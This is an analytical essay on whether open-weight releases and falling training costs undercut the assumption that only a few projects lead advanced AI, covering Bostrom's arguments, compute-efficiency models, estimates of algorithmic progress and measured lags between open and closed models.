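# Did the spread of AI capabilities refute the assumption that only a few projects would lead?

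## The assumption that few projects would build advanced AI, and its five parts

The few-projects picture is the assumption that only a few projects can build the most advanced AI, so their choices largely decide how it goes. A project can be a company, a government programme or a mixture of the two. Writers on AI strategy rarely defend the assumption at length. They presume it when they ask what the leading company should do or how a government should supervise that company. Since 2023, anyone with suitable hardware has been able to download AI models that are not far behind the best, which is in tension with the assumption.

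The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the picture its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He asked whether one project might get so far ahead that it could dictate the future, and his answer depended on speed. If the climb from human-level to vastly superhuman ability took hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one started. If it took years or decades, several projects would make the climb at the same time. He was less committal than his reputation suggests about how large the winning project would be. He thought that copying a human brain into a computer would need a lot of equipment and therefore a rich sponsor, but that AI could come from anything between a very large research programme and a "lone hacker". He did think that a government wanting only to keep track of the leader might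 need to watch only "the several best-resourced projects". A cruder version also circulated, in which one AI from one project takes off alone. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports hearing it several times from people who then called it unrealistic.

A promise in OpenAI's Charter rests on the same assumption. The Charter, which Jack Clark (2018) described to a US congressional committee that April as "recently published", concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. That only makes sense if few projects are within reach of AGI at the time, because standing aside would end a race with one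 rival but change almost nothing in a race with forty. OpenAI published newer principles in 2026 that leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though that account looks like a repost and deserves some caution.

Some recent work still assumes that only a few projects would build advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and leans, very tentatively, against having just one, but it doesn't consider a world with hundreds. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, is almost entirely about the rivalry between a couple of developers and their governments. A post on the forum LessWrong, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), objects that the term "open source" appears only once in the scenario.

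### Training, weights and running a model

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To train a language model, a computer compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later training adjusts the weights again according to how well the model does on assigned tasks.

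Compute means computing power, and training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with every answer and every extra copy of the model.

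Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. A model's weights can be stored as a file. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the best AI chip on the market in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needed five chips. Whoever has the file and the chips can run the model, change it by further training and pass it on.

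Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark tests only the tasks its designers chose, so two models can get the same score and still perform differently in ordinary work. The frontier, or leading edge, is the highest level of capability that any AI system has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to borrow from a closed model without seeing its weights.

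Several events challenged the assumption that few projects would build advanced AI. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. That July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. An essay from early 2025, *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, described R1 as close to the best closed models then available to the public. Small teams found the reasoning technique cheap to copy. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* mentions a $4,500 training run that made a tiny open model competitive with the leading models at high-school mathematics but left it "hilariously awful" at everything else. Chinese companies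 including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI kept publishing weights through 2026.

### Five claims inside one picture

The few-projects assumption combines at least five claims, and evidence against one often doesn't affect the others. Whether those events refuted the assumption therefore depends on which claim is meant. The labels for the claims are for convenience and don't come from any source.

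The origination claim is that only a few projects can be first to reach a new level of capability. Refuting it would take repeated cases of projects outside that small group reaching new levels first, such as a series of records set by teams with ordinary budgets. Bostrom thought a small team could take the decisive step if AI rested on a few basic principles, but that this was less likely if AI needed many parts tuned to work together. He added that small teams would have a better chance if most earlier progress was in the open literature. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Robin Hanson argued against the strong, one-project version of the claim. In his account, intelligence consists of thousands of good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no way for one project to out-innovate the rest of the world.

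A newcomer that spends as much as the incumbents and takes the lead weakens the origination claim but doesn't refute it, because it adds only one project to a short list of leaders. A model that catches up some months later has no bearing on the claim, however little it cost. This includes DeepSeek-R1, even though the way it caught up was striking.

Exclusivity is the claim that a level of capability, once reached, stays with the few leading projects. One clear counterexample refutes it for that level. If a closed model can do some job in March and a downloadable one does it equally well in November, that level is no longer exclusive. Matching the closed model's benchmark score but doing worse in practice would only weaken the claim. Selling access is little evidence against exclusivity, because a developer with a million customers can still monitor them, refuse them or switch the service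 off.

The spread of one level of AI capability doesn't prove that the next will spread too. Bostrom compared leader and follower to racing cyclists, where a rider who stays close behind another is sheltered from the wind. A project close behind the leader can copy its methods, but one that falls too far back can lose that ability, because the leader may have moved to methods that the follower's equipment cannot use. Hanson argued that isolation also hurts the leader, because a project that keeps others from building on its gains gives up revenue that would help it grow.

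The lead-time claim is that the leaders' advantage lasts long enough to be used for safety work or defence. Whether it does depends on how long the work takes as well as on the size of the lead. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), supposes that making an AI controllable takes six months after the rest of the system is fully functional. A leader with a nine-month advantage could then do the work and stay in front, but one with a four-month advantage would have to skip the work or give up the lead, possibly to someone less careful. A leader can also use its advantage to run a safer system that is slower or less capable than it might have been.

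The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In an example from *Superintelligence*, an AI takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and another three to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its pursuer reached the point of self-driven improvement. For comparison, Bostrom collected the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in developing six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The gaps ranged from about one month to about sixty.

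A leader with less time than its work required would refute the lead-time claim. A shrinking lead only weakens the claim if it still lasts longer than the work. The lead over the nearest rival determines whether a company can pause without being overtaken, while the lead over the first open-weight model determines how long everyone else has to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the new capability could be used to break into.

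The scale claim is that only a few actors can run advanced AI in very large quantities, because model weights are cheap to copy but chips are expensive. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* points out that more computing power means more copies at work, or faster ones, and argues that governments should track large users of it. The claim would be false if mid-sized firms and states ran near-best models in the same quantities as the largest developers. Cheaper inference may not weaken it. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper for everybody, small and large users both get ten times as many copies for their money, and the ratio between them stays the same. Bostrom doubted in 2017 that computing power would become very concentrated, writing that it was fairly widely distributed and that wealth could buy it. He thought a single company or small group was more likely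 to discover a critical algorithm than to get hold of most of the world's computers.

Policy rests mostly on the sufficiency claim, that influencing or overseeing those few projects is enough to determine the outcome. Bostrom cautioned from the start that watching the best-resourced projects may be enough to track the leader, but preventing all unauthorised work would take far more comprehensive surveillance, because many small projects and individuals can make at least some progress. He also expected intelligence agencies to start watching once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence was near. Carrigan (2023) quotes that passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and, as the title indicates, finds the expectation exaggerated.

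The sufficiency claim would fail if an outsider running its own copy of a model changed the outcome in a way that no rule binding the few could have prevented. Growth in the number of capable outsiders, if none of them does this, weakens the claim without refuting it. Years without such an event are only weak evidence for it. Much also depends on which capabilities are dangerous, because even perfect control of the most advanced models would not prevent a harm that requires only a capability outsiders have had for two years.

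### Three imagined worlds

If every new capability became downloadable four months after one company reached it, one company would still come first each time, so the origination claim would hold, but the exclusivity claim would be false at every level. Whether the lead-time claim held would depend on what the lead was needed for. Four months might be enough to fix a known class of software flaws, but it is less than the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. Whether the sufficiency claim held would depend on where the downloads came from. A regulator with power over only the leading company could stop the releases if that company was publishing its own weights, but not if rivals were rebuilding each capability themselves.

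Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes something close to the version with rivals. In her account, large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, and smaller teams reproduce it soon afterwards with far fewer resources. She doubts that the large organisations could protect their software from a determined and well-funded thief. She worries that very many people might then be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI.

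If ten companies share the lead and release nothing, exclusivity holds, since nothing leaves the group. The origination claim is too loose to settle whether ten still counts as few. No member has a lead over the other nine, so a company that pauses falls behind, though the ten together can take as much time as they want if they agree to. Bostrom expected coordination to get harder as the pool of competitors grows, and a large enough pool to contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. To illustrate with numbers that are not Bostrom's, if each team independently has a one-in-ten chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless team is 27% with three teams and 65% with ten. The sufficiency claim can therefore fail even with no open weights and perfect secrecy. A regulator able to bind all ten would make it hold, and binding ten is harder than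 binding three but much easier than binding everyone.

In the last case, one company keeps its best model to itself. This seems to fit the few-projects assumption most closely, but it is the hardest case to assess from outside. Public scores come from released models, so the measured lag between the leader and its rivals understates the true one. The lead-time claim could hold by a wide margin without anyone outside the company knowing. Securing the weights does not guarantee exclusivity, since a rival may still steal them or reach the same level independently. Overseeing this company would come as close to being sufficient as oversight ever does, but the overseer would need to inspect the models it runs internally as well as its products.

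The scale claim could be true or false in any of these worlds, because their descriptions don't specify who owns the computers. Ten companies with equally good models could have data centres of very different sizes, and a freely downloadable model could still run mostly in three firms' data centres.

### The argument from spread and the reply from cost

Some people argue that open weights and distillation ended the concentration of advanced AI in a few projects. Their reasoning is that open-weight models come close to the best closed ones, and that once weights are public, nobody can recall them and anybody can retrain them. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* cites research in which further training on a few dozen examples removed a model's safety constraints. On this view, keeping a model closed gives only limited protection, because competitors can use the answers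 a company sells to train their own models by distillation. Proponents also say publication will continue because powerful companies and governments want it to. They conclude that no small group holds advanced AI, and that a safety strategy of making a few companies' systems trustworthy and then restricting access to them has lost its basis.

The premise about recall is solid, but the one about continued publication is weaker. In 2025 *It Is Untenable* relied on Meta's ideological commitment to open release, which a company can drop when its business changes. The "close to the best" premise needs the most care, because it is a measurement that depends on the test and the date. The early-2025 essay went further, predicting that open models might overtake closed ones. Unlike the rest of the argument, that forecast would undermine the origination claim if it came true.

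The reply from cost is that few projects can match the leaders' spending, which has reached tens of billions of dollars a year. Each new level of capability takes more training compute than the last, and more research compute, which is all the computing spent on developing models, including failed runs and experiments. Imitators also cannot distil a model that does not exist yet, or one that its owner lets no outsider query. The leaders have also become secretive. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that *It Is Untenable* quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner observed that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and predicted "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models. The LessWrong writer answered in 2025 that the prediction was not holding up well, since open models were only about a year behind.

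Cost does not reduce the number of leaders to one. Forethought points out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can take half the market and still cover its costs. By the same reasoning, a market split equally has room for about as many projects as revenue divided by training cost. Rising costs reduce that number only if revenue grows more slowly. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

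The two arguments barely conflict. The argument from spread is that capability does not stay where it arises, which contradicts the exclusivity claim. The reply from cost is that capability arises in only a few places, which supports the origination claim. Both conclusions are true in the world of four-month downloads. Bostrom made both points in one paragraph in 2017. He expected that if everybody had the same algorithms, more actors would be able to use AI near the leading edge, and that access to computation and data would account for most of the remaining differences.

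The comments on *It Is Untenable* show a disagreement over how much a one-year lag matters. One commenter held that during an explosive burst of AI progress, a year's lag is "so long that it means irrelevance". The post's writer was not persuaded. In *AI 2027*, an AI of February 2028 can plan the release of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere, and with a one-year lag anyone could download that ability by February 2029. The writer did not see how the same system could be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next. One of the scenario's authors replied, stressing that he was not confident, that by then many far stronger systems would be at work. He thought their surveillance would probably catch terrorists who tried to release the organism, and if it didn't, the systems would know how to stop the organism or at least limit the damage.

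The two sides disagree about whether a capability is dangerous because of its absolute level or because of how far it is ahead of what the defenders have. If the absolute level matters, the sufficiency claim fails soon after the exclusivity claim does. If the distance matters, the sufficiency claim can still hold after the exclusivity claim fails, based on lead time and scale, but only if the strongest systems are used for defence and the people who control them want them to be.

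## Why cheaper training spreads capability but can leave the leader ahead

Training keeps getting cheaper, so advanced capabilities could arise in a few places and still reach many people, even if nobody leaked, published or copied a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how this happens. Its main idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines what changes when AI systems need less data to learn a task. The 2023 paper examines what changes when they need less spending on training compute.

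### From money to performance

Training turns money into performance in two steps. First, a developer spends *i* dollars on computing and gets *b* calculations. Hardware price-performance, *H*, is the number of calculations per dollar, and it depends on the speed and price of chips. The training run then uses those calculations to produce a model with performance *p*. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is how much performance the run gets from them, and it depends on how good the training methods are.

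*b* = *H*(*i*)

*p* = *A*(*b*)

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)) = *C*(*i*)

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function *C* compute efficiency. They use "performance" for something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word, and "capability" for what a model can do in the world, such as writing working code. A capability may appear quite suddenly as performance improves.

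Chips and training methods both improve, so any investment *i* buys more performance next year than this year, or *C*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *C*ₜ(*i*). The performance effect is the resulting rise in performance for a developer that keeps its spending fixed. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can afford it. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve moves up and to the left, with the performance effect as the vertical shift and the access effect as the horizontal one.

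More spending gives more performance, so if everyone has the same *C*, whoever spends most has the best model at every date, however cheap training has become.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors working towards a "Capability X" that nobody has yet: a large compute investor trying to push the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the other two are well past X. In this first version, each actor's annual spending stays constant, all benefit equally from better chips and methods, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions.

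This argument comes close to assuming that the biggest spender comes first. It gives everyone the same *C*, which rules out a small team with a much better method, so the claim needs support from data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each score came from training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and peculiarities of the individual model. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model at the start of the period and 88% for the best model at the end. The top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold in between.

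This is decent evidence for the origination claim, but it has gaps. The compute figures for the large closed models are outside estimates, although compute was still the main driver when the researchers excluded those models. They also left out reasoning models, because their data don't capture the compute such models use while answering. Including ten reasoning models reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale still mattered most.

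### What a billion-dollar result costs later

Suppose that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold and chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar. If these gains multiply, the cost of the result falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year. A result that cost $1 billion would then cost about $256 million after one year and about $66 million after two.

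In an example with invented budgets, a large investor spends $1 billion on a training run, a company $50 million and an individual $10,000. The company can train its own version of the billion-dollar model after about 2.2 years, and the individual after about 8.5 years. At the 2.2-year point, the large investor, still spending $1 billion, has 20 times the effective compute it started with (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms).

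A cost decline of 3.9-fold a year is roughly in line with older cases, or somewhat faster. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a decline of about 3.8-fold a year. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that the company Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price, or about 3.2-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, describes a slower case. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later the nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold drop, but only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar result would still cost about $160 million after two years.

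Chips may be improving faster than the example assumes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips people bought rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Replacing the example's 30% with that figure lowers the cost after two years from $66 million to about $50 million, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

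All these costs cover only the final training run. A follower also pays for staff, experiments and failures, so it may be able to afford the run but not produce the model.

### How far behind a follower is

The same reasoning gives a lag. Suppose the leader always trains with *r* times as much compute as the follower, both use the same methods, and the effective compute of each grows *g*-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after τ years, when its growth has made up the ratio:

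*g*^τ = *r*, so τ = ln *r* / ln *g*

For *r* = 10 and *g* = 12, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The tenfold ratio is a rough figure for the leaders' compute advantage, which a later section examines. The growth rate is close to the one in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10 to be conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2- to 6-fold. Multiplying these gives a *g* between 10 and 30. The lag is 12 months if *g* is 10 and 8 months if it is 30.

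This *g* includes growing budgets, which the three-actor story does not. If both sides kept their spending flat, only the 3.9-fold efficiency gain would remain, and the follower would need about 20 months.

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a long lead requires a very large advantage. At *g* = 12, doubling the ratio adds only 3.3 months, and a hundredfold advantage gives 22 months, twice what a tenfold advantage gives. A modest lead requires a fairly small advantage, and the six months of control work in Bostrom's example would need an effective gap of about 3.5-fold.

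Open-weight models have recently trailed by about four months, as the next section describes. At *g* = 12, the formula gives an effective gap of only about 2.3-fold for a four-month lag. For a tenfold gap to produce the same lag, effective compute would have to grow 1,000-fold a year, far above any estimate of overall growth. So at least one of the assumptions fails for these followers.

A follower could appear closer to the leader than the formula predicts for several reasons. The gap in training compute may be much less than tenfold, because a company's total computing power is a poor guide to how much it uses for any one model. The follower may have better methods, or it may be training on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Its benchmark scores may overstate its ability, or the leader may be holding back stronger models. The formula is an illustration and can't be used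 to tell which of these explanations apply.

### How fast algorithms improve

Both examples used an algorithmic gain of 3-fold a year, but published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The 3-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measures progress from 2012 to 2023 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3- to 4-fold a year.

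Estimates for inference are similar. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold of that to algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled that work with three training-side estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5).

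The agreement may be partly an accident, because training efficiency and inference efficiency are different quantities. The post on nanochat makes this objection and gives a much lower figure for the core learning algorithm. Its writer thinks improvements to the algorithm have added up to less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and one correction to how developers sized their training runs. The rest of the gains would come from better data, distillation and tuning to particular hardware. The writer, who admits to having no experience of training language models, also thinks Epoch AI's older figure is largely an artefact. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with model size, so building bigger models makes a switch from 2018 look like new progress every year.

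The label for these gains may not matter much for the access effect, since a follower that can train on better data saves money whatever the gain is called. The label matters a great deal if one company owns the data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimated that algorithms improve about 6-fold a year. They used families of models that share a training recipe to estimate how much capability rises with compute, then attributed the remaining improvement among frontier models to algorithms. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the result depends heavily on which one they use. The estimate is 5-fold with Llama, 4-fold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1- to 50-fold. When they instead tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date,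 whatever their size, the central estimate rose to about 9-fold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for compute. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the writer's own judgement gives about 60-fold. Its final estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, the post compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and used roughly a tenth of the training compute, although it cost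 more to run because it produced much more text per answer.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the individual lines ranged from barely above 1-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The writer removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic still objected that developers increasingly train towards the benchmarks, and that reasoning models reduce training compute by using more compute for inference. But the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catching up, and forecast a drop of about 13-fold over the following year.

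Both worked examples are about catching up, so MIRI's number is the right kind to use, even though it is the least reliable. The other kind measures progress at the frontier, meaning how much better the best models would become if compute stayed the same. A follower can improve faster than that because it knows the result is possible and can often train on the outputs of the leader's model.

The table applies each estimate to the two examples. The 1.3-fold improvement in chips stays the same. For the lag, training compute grows 4-fold a year, the rate implied by *g* = 12 when algorithms improve 3-fold.

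| Algorithmic gain per year | Source | $1 billion result after one year | After two years | Lag behind a leader with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | $592 million | $350 million | 17 months |
| 3× | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | $256 million | $66 million | 11 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | $128 million | $16 million | 9 months |
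| 16× | MIRI, median | $48 million | $2.3 million | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted | $13 million | $0.16 million | 5 months |

The cost after two years varies about 2,000-fold between the top and bottom rows, while the lag varies only about 3.5-fold. Predicting who will be able to afford a capability in two years therefore requires a quite precise estimate of how fast its cost falls, which nobody has. The $160,000 in the bottom row is especially doubtful because many of MIRI's lines for the higher scores cover less than a year of data.

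MIRI's rates imply a lag close to the observed four months, but they restate that short lag in other units as much as they explain it. The rates are based on followers matching earlier scores, so they already include the effect of any distillation or training towards the test.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed to train a model of a given capability. It points out that a legal threshold based on training compute would therefore have to keep falling to catch the same dangerous models, until small clusters that nobody monitors were enough to train them.

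### What narrows or widens the gap

Pilz and colleagues considered several conditions that change the leader's advantage, most of them by relaxing their own assumptions. They wrote in 2023, so we can compare these conditions with what happened next.

A **performance ceiling** helps followers. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from better training on that task, while followers still benefit from the access effect. Many individual benchmarks since 2023 have reached their maximum within a year or two, and some within months, according to Ho and colleagues. AI as a whole has shown no such ceiling so far. On their combined scale, the best models improved each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with signs of faster progress from April 2024. The length of software and research tasks that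 models complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to figures from the evaluation group METR that Tadepalli uses. Ceilings probably explain part of why followers look so close to the leader on older tests. They also matter for practical uses with modest demands, such as filtering abusive comments, where last year's model may be good enough.

Unequal growth in investment widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that the largest investors were increasing their spending much faster than others, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. In the lag example, if the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the follower's only 6-fold, the lag starts at about 15 months and grows by almost 5 months every year. The leaders did keep scaling, as the 5-fold annual growth in training compute shows. Yet a lag of around four months would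 be unlikely if followers were falling steadily further behind. Presumably, the open-weight developers closest to the frontier have scaled up nearly as fast or found help elsewhere, and the widening gap applies to universities and small firms that train their own models.

Secret algorithms also favour the leader, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected advances to spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability, and concluded that this may slow the spread of technology. But the differences mattered most in small, cheap models. At the frontier, the developer's own methods explained only a small part of the improvement from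 early 2023 to early 2025. These data don't cover reasoning models, whose one conspicuous secret, how to train them, didn't stay secret for long after DeepSeek released R1.

Developers with equal access to an algorithm may not benefit from it equally, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs at different sizes to test whether the largest historical algorithmic gains grow with scale. Judging by the post on nanochat, the gains from switching to the Transformer seem to. If that is common, a published method helps the developer with more compute more, and the follower is further behind than the ratio of their compute suggests.

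Winner-takes-all effects could keep a leader dominant after it loses its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues mention economies of scale, exclusionary tactics, and Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to a rival harder. The evidence since then is thin and mostly indirect. In late 2025 the ten highest-scoring models on Ho and colleagues' scale came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, probably only months apart. Prices for a given level of performance were also falling fast, which one would not expect from an entrenched monopolist. Neither fact rules out lock-in among business customers. But a rival could still have the capability even if customers were locked in, so this kind of lock-in bears more on the scale claim than on exclusivity.

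Released weights are the condition that events since 2023 fit most clearly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the assumption that people can only use what they train themselves no longer holds. Pilz and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 as an example, and Chinese developers have since published models routinely. In the example above, the individual with $10,000 would have waited 8.5 years to train a copy of the billion-dollar model. With open weights, the wait lasts only until a developer that can match the model publishes its own, and the individual needs hardware to run it but no training budget. The access effect still matters because it determines how many developers can afford to train a model that they could then publish. Only one of them needs to do so, and at $66 million after two years, that could be a fairly ordinary company.

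## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

Several groups have measured how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a given closed one. Most found between two and seven months. The estimates differ partly because the groups use different tests and partly because people use "lag" to mean more than one quantity.

### Lag and score gap

Suppose each model gets a single score. Write *C*(*t*) for the best score among closed models that the public can use on day *t*, and *O*(*t*) for the best score among open-weight models. The score gap on that day is a number of points:

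*G*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) − *O*(*t*)

The lag is a length of time, and it belongs to a score *s*:

*L*(*s*) = (first day on which *O* reaches *s*) − (first day on which *C* reaches *s*)

The lag for a score is fixed once an open-weight model matches it. Until then, there is only a waiting time that grows every day, so an average of lags leaves out the scores that only closed models have reached. *C*(*t*) also excludes models that companies keep for internal use.

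Headlines often report how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model, which is different from the lag when that open-weight model came out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both numbers for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. Claude Fable 5.1, from the US company Anthropic, had matched that score 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, and the headline number was 93 days because it included the 29 days since Kimi's release.

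A fairly short lag in time can coincide with a large gap in scores. Moonshot AI released an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. Epoch AI scores them at 151.60 and 159.35 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The gap of almost 8 points is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Yet closed models had passed Kimi's score only about five months earlier, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) in November 2025. The release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap by 1.6 points, from 6.1, but did not change the lag for Kimi's score.

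If closed models improve at a steady rate, the capability gap is roughly that rate multiplied by the lag. If they stopped improving, an open-weight model released a year later could still match them. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research measured the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, or one doubling. The best closed models could do tasks that take people about three hours, which would put an open-weight model at about an hour and a half.

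A difference of a few points between two models' scores can also change the measured lag by months, because the best closed score rises in steps. Raschka gives DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, a lag of 130 days, which goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. If R1 had scored a little above o1-preview, the count would probably have started from the release of the full o1 that December, and the lag would have been less than seven weeks.

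### Measurements across many subjects

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day, the May calculation takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI and finds the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better. Epoch AI tests significance by resampling its benchmark results many times and recomputing every model's score each time. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, the two count as level. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate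 score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The six-month figure fits the score gap better. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top ECI score rose by about 1.1 points a month, so the 8-point gap is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is better read as the time after which an open-weight model can no longer be told apart from the older closed one.

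The move from three months to four does not establish a widening trend. One number covers almost three years and the other covers only five months, in which two or three releases can shift the average. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits its scale with new data. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 edition and about 147 in the May 2026 edition, while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the difference between their scores halved although neither model had changed.

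Raschka's list shows no steady narrowing either. Going by the dates the weights became public, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026. These are selected flagship releases, so they are weak evidence of the gap in the months between them.

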